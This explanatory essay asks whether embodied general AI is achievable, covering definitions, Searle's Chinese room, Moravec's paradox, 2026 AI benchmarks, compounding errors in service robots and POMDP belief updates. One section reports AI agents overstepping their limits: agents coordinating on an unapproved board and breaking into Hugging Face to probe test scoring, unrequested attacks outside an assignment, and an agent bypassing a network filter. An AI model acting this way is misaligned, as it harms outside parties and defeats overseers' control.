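# Is embodied hard AI achievable? Learning software and the integration of perception, planning and manipulation in service robots

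## What is embodied hard AI, and what does a service robot have to do?

Embodied hard AI is an artificial system that acts through a body with about the generality and independence of a person. It could do an ordinary job in an ordinary place by itself, even if nobody had prepared it for either. Nobody has built such a system, although software without a body can already write essays and pass professional examinations. The closest existing machines are service robots, which do useful tasks for people outside industrial production, for example in homes, hospitals or shops. Sven Behnke, a roboticist whose team has won the RoboCup@Home contest for household robots four times, judged in *Towards Conscious Service Robots* (2025) that no robot could yet both move about and handle objects well enough for open-ended work in the real world.

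The phrase "embodied hard AI" has no standard definition, but related terms do. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) describes "embodied AI" as any AI system that combines cognitive capabilities with a physical body and so can interact with its surroundings. A robot that can only vacuum floors may qualify. The closest match to "embodied hard AI" is "Embodied AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which Wang and Sun (2025) define in *Toward Embodied AGI* as embodied AI that interacts in a human-like way and performs diverse, open-ended tasks with human-level proficiency. They describe five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. A level 1 robot does a single task, such as grasping. A level 2 robot strings together skills from a fixed library, and a level 3 robot covers many kinds of task but is unreliable on new ones. Level 4 robots handle a broad range of unseen tasks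 with a little human help, which level 5 robots no longer need. In May 2025, Wang and Sun placed the field between levels 1 and 2.

Their top level also includes self-awareness and a grasp of social relationships. Embodied hard AI requires neither, so a robot that could run a stranger's kitchen unaided would count. *Physical AI* (2026) requires a machine to acquire new competence when its existing knowledge falls short, without engineers having to redesign it for each task. Embodied hard AI should require this too, because generality is hard to imagine without it.

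"Hard AI" also sounds like "strong AI", which is a claim about minds. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used that name for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. To argue against this, he imagined himself in a locked room, matching Chinese symbols by their shapes according to an English rulebook. His answers pass for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Some critics replied that the program lacked a body, and that a computer driving a robot with a camera and limbs would understand. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and some of his replies drive the motors, but he still only matches symbols by their shapes.

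Philosophers have argued over this ever since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts. Roboticists don't need to settle the debate, because Searle grants from the start that the outward behaviour could be perfect. If he is right, a robot might still do housework without understanding anything. Even if he is wrong and a computer could have a mind, it might be unable to lift a cup.

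Most definitions of general AI also leave out physical tasks, so a company could meet one of them without building a robot. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten equally weighted components such as mathematical ability. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which draws on the same theory of human abilities, acknowledges that a system could score 95% on the paper's measure and still lack motor control, touch feedback or the ability to navigate real places. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to exclude walking because it covers "pretty much any cognitive task". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that excluding physical tasks is a value judgement about which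 tasks matter, since physical tasks seem no harder to define and measure than mental ones.

### Three meanings of "achievable"

The question of whether embodied hard AI is achievable in principle is nearly settled, because human bodies already do everything the definition requires. Searle himself held that a machine could think, since people are such machines. He denied only that running a program is enough by itself, and he left open whether other materials could do what brains do. Anyone who denies that embodied hard AI is possible in principle would have to argue that physical competence, apart from understanding, depends on something no manufactured device could have, and nothing in Searle's argument supports that.

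It is harder to say whether present methods can achieve embodied hard AI with more data, larger networks and better hands, or whether a new discovery is needed. Wang and Sun thought present methods could not, and found existing model designs and training methods inadequate even for their level 3. Behnke argues that robots will need causal models, working memory, planning and the ability to monitor their own reasoning, in addition to the pattern recognition at which deep learning excels. Both judgements concern the methods of early 2025 and need checking against later results.

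Whether embodied hard AI will be achieved soon can't be answered without specifying a date and a test. The answer is partly independent of whether present methods are sufficient. They might be sufficient but still need forty years of data collection, or they might fail and be replaced within five years. For example, *Cognitive Systems* (Christensen, Sloman and colleagues, 2009) reports that the European project CoSy, which studied household robots from 2004 to 2008, took human-like performance as its long-term vision but assumed from the outset that it would stay far out of reach for many years.

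### Clearing five dishes

The small job of clearing a table shows what the definition involves. A robot with one arm on a wheeled base stands in a kitchen, and its owner tells it to move the dishes from the table into the dishwasher, which is shut. The table holds a dinner plate with a soup bowl on it, a glass, a mug and an oval serving dish.

Christensen and colleagues motivated CoSy with much the same scene, which they called deliberately futuristic. Their imaginary robot, Fido, moves the plates and cutlery first and leaves the glasses until last, explaining that its movements can be clumsy. When one object remains, Fido asks what to do with it and is told that it is a vase and should stay where it is.

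The robot's work begins with perception, which means finding out what is where. A colour image from a high-definition camera contains about six million numbers, so at 30 images a second, the rate Behnke gives as typical, the camera produces nearly 190 million numbers a second. The robot must extract from them a description such as "a glass, upright, near the left edge". A rigid object has six degrees of freedom, so locating it takes six numbers, three for its position and three for the way it is turned. The glass is hard to locate because transparent and shiny surfaces interfere with depth measurement.

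Even a perfect image leaves out much of what the robot needs to know. The mug may still hold coffee, the bowl may be stuck to the plate with dried soup, and the dishwasher may be full of clean dishes. State estimation means keeping track of such possibilities and how likely each one is. Behnke points out that the robot can also act to find out, by moving its camera, touching an object to judge its weight or opening a container. The robot should therefore open the dishwasher before picking anything up, and it needs its only hand free to do so anyway.

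Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order. Five dishes can be removed in 120 different orders. The bowl has to come off before the plate, which leaves 60, and Fido's rule about glasses reduces these to 12. For each order, the robot must also choose where to put each dish in the rack, where the serving dish may block the slots that the plate needs. The robot could start with an order that seems workable and find at the fourth dish that nothing else will fit.

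To move its arm, the robot must find joint angles that put the hand in each position it needs to reach, and a path that avoids the chair, the open door and the dishes still on the table. Roboticists usually also call a machine's independently moving joints its degrees of freedom, and Behnke counts more than 50 in a typical human-shaped robot. ISO's draft robotics vocabulary (2025) reserves the term for the six or fewer variables that describe a single body's motion. An arm with seven joints has one more than it needs to position and orient the hand. It can hold the glass still while its elbow swings, which helps it reach around obstacles but also means that infinitely many arm positions fit the same grasp.

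Contact can abruptly change how an object moves. A glass moves freely through the air until it touches a prong of the rack, and then it cannot move any further in that direction. A wet plate stays firmly between the fingers until the grip loosens slightly, and then it slides. Behnke lists these abrupt changes among the main difficulties for learning methods, since a tiny difference in position or force can produce a completely different result. People can handle these changes while holding a conversation. The contrast between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines is called Moravec's paradox.

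Finally, the robot checks whether the glass is standing in the rack and whether the bowl came away from the plate or took the plate with it. If something went wrong, it has to revise its model of the kitchen and plan again. This cycle is the sense-plan-act loop. It matches Behnke's description of what a service robot must do, which is to model its surroundings from sensor measurements, plan, carry out the plan despite disturbances and monitor the outcome. Each stage uses the results of the one before, so errors compound.

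Whatever the machinery inside, its overall effect is to turn what the robot senses into what it does next. The function that does this is the robot's policy. In symbols,

a_t = π(o_1, …, o_t, ℓ)

where o_1 to o_t are the observations up to the present moment t, ℓ is the instruction to clear the table, a_t is the next action and π is the policy. Many policies use only the latest observation, o_t. For the dishes that can be too little: once the robot has looked into the mug and turned away, only the earlier observation shows that there was coffee in it.

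A policy runs in a closed loop if the robot senses the result of each action and adjusts the next one. Suppose the owner nudges the glass two centimetres while the arm is reaching for it. A closed-loop robot sees the change and shifts its hand, while an open-loop robot, which looks once and then carries out a fixed movement, misses the glass or knocks it over. Kasaei, Melsen and colleagues (2020), in *The State of Lifelong Learning in Service Robots*, describe the usual closed-loop arrangement, in which the robot selects one or more elementary actions, executes them, senses again and repeats.

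### Who moves the arm

A video of a robot clearing five dishes does not show whether software or a person in another room controlled the arm. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, either to get the work done or to record movements from which a policy can later learn. ISO's definition of a robot includes a degree of autonomy, both in the edition now in force (ISO, 2021) and in the new draft, on which ISO is still consulting its members. The draft therefore gives a remote-controlled manipulator as an example of a "robotic device" that is not a robot.

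The draft defines automatic operation as the execution of programmed tasks. An automatic dish-clearing robot would move to five stored positions and close its hand at each, which would work only if someone had put the dishes exactly there. In autonomous operation, the robot uses what it senses to accomplish its mission without direct human intervention. An autonomous robot can still take orders, since the draft's example of the autonomous mode is a service robot waiting for a command.

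The draft has no entry for supervised operation, which lies between teleoperation and autonomy. The robot acts by itself while a person watches, on the spot or through a camera, and steps in when something goes wrong. Each rescue, correction or takeover is an intervention. The draft defines a semi-autonomous mode, but there the person and the program steer at the same time and either may override the other, whereas a supervisor may do nothing for hours. Deciding whether a robot did a job alone takes some judgement. If Fido asks about the vase, that hardly counts against it, because a human guest helping with the dishes might ask the same thing. But if a remote worker has to guide the gripper around the vase, the robot has not done the job alone.

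Autonomy is also easy to achieve in a machine that does only one thing, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. A teleoperated arm can attempt nearly any task its operator can think of, but it depends entirely on that operator. Embodied hard AI requires autonomy and generality in the same machine.

### Why a home is harder than a factory cell

Robots have worked in car factories for decades, and they succeed there partly because engineers have arranged the factory around them. Parts arrive in known places and orientations, under constant light. A robot there mostly needs repeatability, the ability to return to the same position repeatedly. Fences or other safeguards keep people away while it moves.

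Engineers have tried to bring some of that order to dishwashing. Kasaei and colleagues describe Busboy, a system in which a wheeled robot with a tray collected empty mugs from people and took them to a fixed spot beside a stationary arm, which loaded them into a dishwasher rack. Its vision system could detect only mugs, and the designers had computed the grasps in advance. Busboy did part of the five-dish job, but its setup removed most of what makes that job difficult.

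Homes are not arranged for the robot's benefit. Plates differ in size, weight and glaze, and they may be stacked, half hidden or under a napkin. Behnke stresses that each object varies by itself and that the possible arrangements of several objects are endless. Kitchen layouts differ between homes, and a single kitchen changes when the family buys a new refrigerator or moves the table. The robot itself also changes as its joints wear. Current machine learning is based on the assumption that a trained system will meet the same distribution of situations in use as in training. Behnke warns that where this assumption fails, a seemingly small change can cause a catastrophic failure.

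A robot in a home can be slower and less precise than one in a factory. A factory needs the same weld every minute to within a fraction of a millimetre, while a plate can lean a little in its rack and clearing the table can take twenty minutes. But the robot's designers have less control over the people in a home than over anything else in it. People leave chairs pulled out, reach across the robot's arm for the salt, and decide to finish their coffee after the robot has picked up the mug.

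## Does learning software already behave autonomously and intelligently?

If the owner decides to finish her coffee after the robot has picked up the mug, the robot needs software that can handle a situation nobody prepared it for. Most engineers would now use learning software, which is shaped by a training procedure rather than by rules a programmer writes. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the software's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Sceptics have long argued that software made this way does not act or think independently, however well it performs. Their argument runs as follows, though no single author gives it in exactly this form.

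1. Learning software fits patterns in data that people chose.
2. It pursues goals that people set.
3. It does not keep learning after its training ends.
4. It does not ground its concepts in action. It can use the word "mug" correctly but has never picked one up.
5. Therefore it lacks autonomous intelligence in the human sense.

People also learn from textbooks chosen by others and work towards goals set by an employer. We still consider them autonomous because they act sensibly in situations that the textbook or the instructions don't cover. Whether learning software is autonomous therefore depends largely on what it does in such situations.

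### The sceptics' reasons

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people find their way about mostly by bodily know-how, which they could not write down as facts and rules. Someone carrying a full bowl of soup, for example, feels it tilt and corrects it without consulting a rule. Dreyfus was criticising programs built from explicit rules. Learned networks contain no such rules, but he extended the argument to them in the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, arguing that a network would generalise from its examples as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs.

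Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, reached a similar view in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991). He complained that the AI programs of his day did not take part in a world at all, but solved one problem after another that someone gave them. He wanted robots to be situated, meaning that they respond to what is around them now instead of to an abstract description. He also wanted them to be embodied, so that their own movements immediately change what they sense. One of his examples was Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that had no symbol for any particular bee. It represented only the bee that was chasing it, so it did not matter if another bee took over the chase.

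Concepts of this kind get their content from what the agent has to do next, and Brooks doubted that they could get it any other way. A program that contains an encyclopedia can define "mug" as a kind of vessel and "vessel" as a kind of container, but each definition only leads to more words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Brooks's solution was to give the agent a body, so that the chain of definitions ends in something the robot can see or push.

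Other sceptics emphasise how people acquire knowledge. In Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, argued that people develop a great deal between birth and adulthood, partly automatically but largely through nurture. He thought researchers were only beginning to understand how to reproduce this in a machine, and could not yet build one that could learn one thing and apply it to a completely different problem. Faster computers alone would not solve this.

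In *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)*, Stefik (2024) asks what a robot would need to know to feed a strawberry to someone who cannot use their arms. It must judge how hard to press the fork, and what to do if the berry squashes or rolls off the plate. It must see whether the person is ready for a bite or about to cough, and it must not hit a tooth. Human carers build such skills on ones they began learning as small children, by handling toys and dealing with other people. Stefik argues that mainstream AI systems do not learn by sensing, acting, experimenting and collaborating. Even the makers of BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated training ground with 1,000 everyday activities, acknowledge that it leaves out every activity that involves interaction with people.

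Behnke looks instead at how an adult mind is organised. People do routine things such as walking without much attention and switch to slower, deliberate thought when something is new. Deliberate thought can hold only three to five items at once. Behnke considers this limit useful because a person who attends only to the mug, the hand and the sink can use the same knowledge in any kitchen. People also keep track of how confident they are, and sometimes notice a mistake just after making it. In his view, the networks that controlled robots when he was writing had only the equivalent of routine processing.

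### Moravec's paradox

Many of these writers share the intuition behind Moravec's paradox, that what is hard for people is often easy for machines and vice versa. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec described how researchers discovered this. By 1965, computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, while a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

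Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have evolved to support both. Abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old. People therefore see and move superbly but reason rather badly. They notice neither, because everybody else also sees and moves superbly and, until recently, nothing reasoned better than people.

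Moravec also thought that robots badly needed more computing power. He believed a billion calculations per second could imitate the retina, and from this he estimated that a whole brain would take ten trillion. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had already objected to an earlier statement of this view, warning that existing ideas might not yield human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power.

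Hardware with roughly the brain's raw computing power now exists. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second, well above Moravec's figure, and still finds that a single H100, a processor widely used for AI, has similar raw power. Robots did not become dexterous when the H100 went on sale, so the 1976 note was right that power alone would not be enough. But Moravec was partly right that computing power mattered, since computer vision began to improve rapidly around 2012, when researchers started running learning methods that mostly dated from the 1980s on graphics processors.

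Erdil finds the evolutionary explanation incomplete. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. A skill's age matters, he argues, only if natural selection also strongly rewarded improvements in it. Nor can evolution have stored the skills themselves in our genes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and at one byte each that makes 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. Evolution can have supplied only the brain's general design, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. Thirty years is roughly 10^9 seconds, so the computation available for that learning is between

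10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 and 10^16 × 10^9 = 10^25 operations.

By Erdil's estimates, leading AI systems already match or exceed this, and they use far more data than a person ever encounters. If they still see and move worse than people, the brain must have better learning methods for those tasks.

This version of the paradox implies that skills perfected by natural selection should vary little between people, which is why they look easy, whereas the best mathematicians outperform ordinary ones by a wide margin. Erdil expected automation to reach mathematical reasoning and software engineering early, and car repair, plumbing and surgery late. He calls this picture speculative, but automation seems to have followed this order so far.

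Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that there is a paradox to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he points out that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both. AI researchers rarely discuss such tasks, because they are either trivial or hopeless. They discuss tasks where people and computers differ, and this selection makes it look as if what is easy for one is hard for the other. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until the breakthrough of 2012, and Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough tomorrow.

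He is right that Moravec's paradox is not a law of nature, and it does not show that dexterous robots are decades away. The sampling objection is weaker against Moravec's original observation, since computers chose good chess moves long before robots could reliably handle the pieces.

Narayanan also rejects the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for computers. Early reasoning programs worked in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, but failed in open ones, where reasoning depends on common sense. He said that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in law or scientific research was still "very much unsolved".

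### What software did in 2026

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), Brooks gave an unusually testable list of seven things that AI could hardly do at all. They included perceiving the world as people do, handling objects, reading a book with understanding, and writing or debugging a computer program. He described programming as "not even in the same galaxy" as existing systems. To show why, he wrote a short C routine, replaced its meaningful names with single letters, and sent it to two colleagues. One experimented with it and guessed that it was walking down a list. The other worked out on paper that it reversed the list. Brooks was confident that no program came close to this, because every programmer would have wanted to use one that did.

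Programmers now use such programs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. This is the company's own figure about its own product, and it does not show how closely people guided the work. Even so, Brooks's reason for confidence no longer holds. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a similar case. Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013 that automation would depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency, but later learning methods overturned this prediction.

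METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures how much they can do without help. It times skilled people on computer tasks, most of them technical, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts this "50% time horizon" at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was about three and a half minutes.

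A 16-hour task takes a person two working days. It contains many decisions that its instructions don't mention, and it usually requires the agent to notice and repair mistakes. Behnke's remark that language models often fail at arithmetic and cannot make proper plans is hard to reconcile with success on such tasks. However, METR has too few longer tasks to measure beyond 16 hours and calls any higher value unreliable. A 50% horizon also means that the software fails half the time on tasks of that length. And because METR chose the tasks and stated what each was for, the result is evidence of how independently the software worked, but provides little evidence about where its goals came from.

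The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to that. The ARC Prize Foundation built it from interactive games without instructions, so a player must experiment to find out what each action does and how to win. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness by 3 September. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. The foundation's Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so 62.7% is the fair figure for comparison. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it has in view at a given moment.

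This counts against the idea that learning software can only pursue goals someone has described to it. It also somewhat weakens Narayanan's contrast between chess and open domains, because the rules of these games are hidden from the player, while the rules of chess are known. But the games are still closed in other ways, since an action always has the effect that the program prescribes and the program contains an exact test for whether the player has won. The foundation itself does not claim that Astra is a general AI.

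Agents have also shown unwelcome independence by acting outside their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked.

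The UK's AI Security Institute later looked for such behaviour in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

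Nobody at OpenAI planned the message board or wanted the break-in. The agents found these means themselves, which shows that learning software is capable of some independent behaviour. But if they were trying to learn how the scoring worked in order to score well, their goal still came from people, and they resembled a student who steals the exam paper. They also fell short of autonomy in ISO's sense, which includes keeping to the mission, just as a service robot would if it left the dishes to break into a neighbour's home.

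The claim that software only fits patterns in data that people chose has also weakened. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and a reward strengthens whatever worked. These actions can reach real systems. The Press Trust of India article *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that in September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. Stefik's complaint that AI systems do not learn by acting is therefore out of date for software. However, people still design the tasks and the rewards, and the agents' experience is of files, programs and websites, not of physical events such as a person hiccuping while a robot feeds them.

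### Learning after training

Moravec imagined a household robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef. He thought the first generation of such robots would keep banging it until the owner moved the robot elsewhere or asked the manufacturer for a fix. The next generation would treat each collision as a kind of pain and lower the weight of the action that caused it, so after enough collisions the robot would chop with its other hand. This is an example of continual learning, in which a system keeps improving from its own experience while it works and retains what it has learnt.

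The weights of most current language models stay fixed after training, but the models can still learn from their context. Brown and colleagues showed this with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They gave the model an invented word with a definition, and it used the word in a sensible sentence. A model with a long context can learn in this way from a whole manual or from the record of its own failed attempts. Playing ARC-AGI-3 requires learning from each move. The claim "It does not keep learning after its training ends" is therefore false if it means that the software cannot learn anything new.

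The model loses what it learns in this way when the context ends, unless another program saves it. Developers can have an agent write notes and read them at the start of the next job. A note such as "use the left hand next to the cabinet" would deal with the elbow problem. Astra scored 37 percentage points higher on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day with a harness that managed its context differently, which suggests how much such arrangements can matter. However, a household robot would have to manage its experience for years, much longer than a game lasts.

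Notes are also a poor substitute for practice. Behnke describes how people rehearse a task until it becomes a habit and no longer needs their attention. A model with fixed weights cannot do this by itself, so even on its thousandth visit to the same kitchen it must read its notes and work everything out again. The notes would also lack the kind of knowledge Dreyfus had in mind, such as exactly how a wet plate feels just before it slips, because nobody can write it down.

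The obvious remedy is to let the weights keep changing. However, networks that train on new material tend to lose what they learnt earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can avoid much of it by mixing old material with the new and retraining in a controlled way, but then they decide what the system learns and when. A robot that changes its habits every evening also poses a safety problem, because its behaviour is no longer exactly what its makers tested. None of the 2026 results described above settles whether a machine can learn on the job for years as a person does, so the sceptics' argument still stands on this point.

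### Does intelligence need a body?

Many of the sceptics believed that learning software's other shortcomings stemmed from its lack of a body. Winfield held that intelligence and body are inseparable, and that engineers would have to design them together, using methods nobody had yet invented. Brooks went further and wrote that everything is "random symbols" to an agent that does not continually take part in the world.

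Some of his evidence came from McCarthy and Warrington's (1988) work on TOB, a patient with brain damage. TOB could look at a picture of a dolphin, name it and talk about where it lives and how people train it. But when asked in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was a fish or a bird. He had no such difficulty with a wheelbarrow. McCarthy and Warrington inferred that the brain organises meanings partly by the sense through which a person accesses them. If so, a human concept of a dolphin includes more than a verbal definition, and a machine that has only the definition lacks part of the concept.

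Brooks also reports that Alan Turing, in a 1948 paper, considered which kinds of intelligence a machine might master and thought that learning languages most needed a body. Turing judged that it depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible", so he recommended games and code-breaking. He was wrong about languages, since language models have learnt dozens of them without locomotion and, in the case of early models, without sense organs.

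In older AI programs, each symbol was equally far from every other, so nothing about the symbol for "mug" made it resemble the symbol for "cup". Behnke notes that a learned network represents a concept as a list of numbers, with related concepts close together and meaningful points in between. Such a network has at least the structure of human concepts, which it learns from the way people use words. Those people had hands and eyes, so the network probably depends indirectly on their physical experience, as a defender of embodiment could argue. This implies only that somebody needed a body at some stage, and leaves open whether every intelligent system needs its own.

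Software can also meet one of Brooks's two requirements without the other more easily than he could have seen in 1991. A software agent at work on a computer system is situated in most of the ways he cared about. The agent's world there has no weight or friction, but it has a continuing history, it contains surprises, other agents change it, and each command alters what the agent meets next. Brooks's slogan that intelligence is "in the eye of the observer" makes it awkward to deny intelligence to an agent that copes with such a world for the equivalent of two days. He was also more careful about necessity than his slogans suggest. He wrote that the human way of organising a mind is clearly sufficient for intelligence, but that nobody knew whether it was necessary.

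On present evidence, a body does not look necessary for a good deal of what people call intelligence, so the fourth premise cannot support the conclusion the sceptics draw from it. A body may still be necessary for understanding in Searle's sense, but observing behaviour cannot settle whether it is. Physical work requires a body by definition, and here a weaker version of the sceptics' point about grounding still holds. A language model can produce the correct statement that a ripe strawberry needs less pressure from the fork than an unripe one, but the arm holding the fork needs a specific force at every instant as a particular strawberry begins to give way.

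## Why is combining perception, planning and manipulation harder than doing each alone?

A robot that feeds someone a strawberry must find the fruit, decide when to offer it and press the fork with the right force. Robots have become fairly good at each of these things separately, and much of the difficulty lies in combining them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, tested single skills and combinations of them in simulated kitchens. Their robot succeeded in 80% of the single-skill tests. When a language model chained the same skills into household tasks that involved moving between workspaces, the robot completed only 19 of 100 attempts.

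### Errors multiply

Suppose a robot clears each dish in four steps: it locates the dish, grasps it, carries it to the dishwasher and sets it in the rack. Five dishes then take 20 steps, and the robot must get all of them right. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, the chance of completing N steps is

p^N

With a success probability of p = 0.99 per step, the robot clears the table about 82% of the time. With 0.97 it does so 54% of the time, and with 0.95 only 36%. A video of 20 good grasps in a row is therefore weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that succeeds at 95% of grasps would manage such a run in more than a third of its attempts. On longer jobs, even with p = 0.99, the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

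A robot that fumbles a mug can often try again. Suppose it gets one retry after every failure, with the same 95% chance of success. A step now fails only if both attempts fail, so the chance of clearing the table is

(1 − 0.05²)^20 ≈ 0.95

A single retry per step therefore raises the robot's success rate from 36% to about 95%. But some failures, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone. If a quarter of all failures are of this kind, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.986, and the robot clears the table only about 75% of the time.

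These calculations assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one step does not change the chances at any other. Real steps often share a cause of failure. A robot could work perfectly in 95 kitchens out of 100 but fail at every step in the other five, where the sun shines into its camera. Its average success rate per step would be 95%, yet it would clear the table in 95% of kitchens, far more than the formula predicts. Retries would not help, because the sun would still be shining into the camera.

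Dependence between steps can also make failure more likely, because each step sets the starting conditions for the next. A grip over the rim may be ideal for lifting a mug but leave no room for the fingers between the prongs of the rack. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) cites such overlooked dependencies as a reason skills that are reliable separately often fail in sequence. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. If every subtask in their 20 household tasks had succeeded independently 80% of the time, the robot would have completed 41% of its attempts, but it completed less than half that many.

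Part of the shortfall came from work that tests of single skills leave out. The researchers classified each of the 81 failed attempts by its earliest uncorrected error. They attributed 21% of the failures to planning, such as choosing the wrong object or losing track of progress, 26% to driving and stopping in the right place, and 53% to manipulation.

### Guesses become facts

When a robot's perception, planning and control are separate modules, each module usually passes only its best estimate to the next. Suppose the vision software assigns a 60% probability to the glass being at the left edge of the table, and 40% to that being a reflection of a glass four centimetres to the right. The planner receives only the left-edge position, so it sends the hand straight there, when it could have moved the camera for a better look.

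In *Towards Reliable Grasping and Manipulation in Household Environments*, Ciocarlie, Hsiao and colleagues describe the PR2, a two-armed robot whose software made an all-or-nothing choice about whether it recognised an object. It compared each object with a database of three-dimensional models. If one matched well enough, the robot used a grasp precomputed for that model. Otherwise, it worked out a grasp from the visible shape. In a test with 15 objects, the software made seven recognition errors, but only two led to failed grasps. In the other five cases, it either failed to recognise a known object that was easy enough to grasp by shape alone (three errors) or mistook an object for a model that closely resembled it (two errors).

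An error in one module therefore doesn't have to make the next one fail, if the next one can tolerate it. Ciocarlie and colleagues still wanted to replace the all-or-nothing choice, so they were working on software that would weigh several possible identifications by confidence and combine them with the raw sensor data.

A robot can also move in ways that make precise knowledge of an object's position unnecessary. *HERB 2.0* (Srinivasa, Berenson and colleagues, 2012) describes a successor to Busboy that sweeps its open hand along the table until a bottle rolls into it, then closes its fingers. The software calculates from which starting positions a given push will capture the bottle, then searches for a push that covers all the places where the bottle might be. Because the robot must allow for the worst case, it sometimes pushes much further than necessary.

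Designers must also decide which module is responsible for what. Srinivasa and colleagues give the example of a full coffee mug. The software that sets the robot's goals could send the movement planner an instruction not to tip the mug, the planner could have that rule built in, or the vision system could label the mug as something to keep upright. They chose to build the rule into the planner. Any of the three would work, but if each module's programmer assumes another module will handle it, nothing will stop the robot from spilling the coffee.

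### Acting changes what the robot can see

A vision system can do well on a fixed set of photographs and still struggle on a robot, because the robot's actions change the view. As the hand closes around a glass, it hides the glass from the camera just when small errors matter most. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) lists such obstructions, by other objects and by the robot's own arms, as a key source of uncertainty in manipulation.

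Driving to the dishwasher also changes what the arm can reach. Wang and colleagues found that their robot often arrived at the right part of the kitchen, which a navigation test would have counted as a success, but stopped where the next action was difficult or impossible. When they added software that checked whether the target was within reach and moved the base if necessary, the robot completed 40 out of 100 attempts, up from 29. This was the largest gain from any of their four additions.

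Some actions are useful mainly for what they reveal. In *Robotic manipulation of multiple objects as a POMDP* (Pajarinen and Kyrki, 2014), a robot moves dirty dishes from a crowded table into a dishwasher, and lifting one object can give it a better view of those behind. A good plan must therefore weigh the value of information against the time it takes to get it.

The standard mathematical description of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations. A state is one complete way the kitchen could be, including where every dish is and whether the mug contains coffee. For each action, the model specifies how likely each new state is, how likely each observation is in that state, and how much reward the robot receives. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state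 and the action, and "partially observable" means that the robot never sees the state directly. It therefore keeps a belief, b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / C

The sum gives the probability of the new state s′ before accounting for the robot's observation. The factor in front increases the probability of states that would explain the observation, and the constant C makes the probabilities add up to one.

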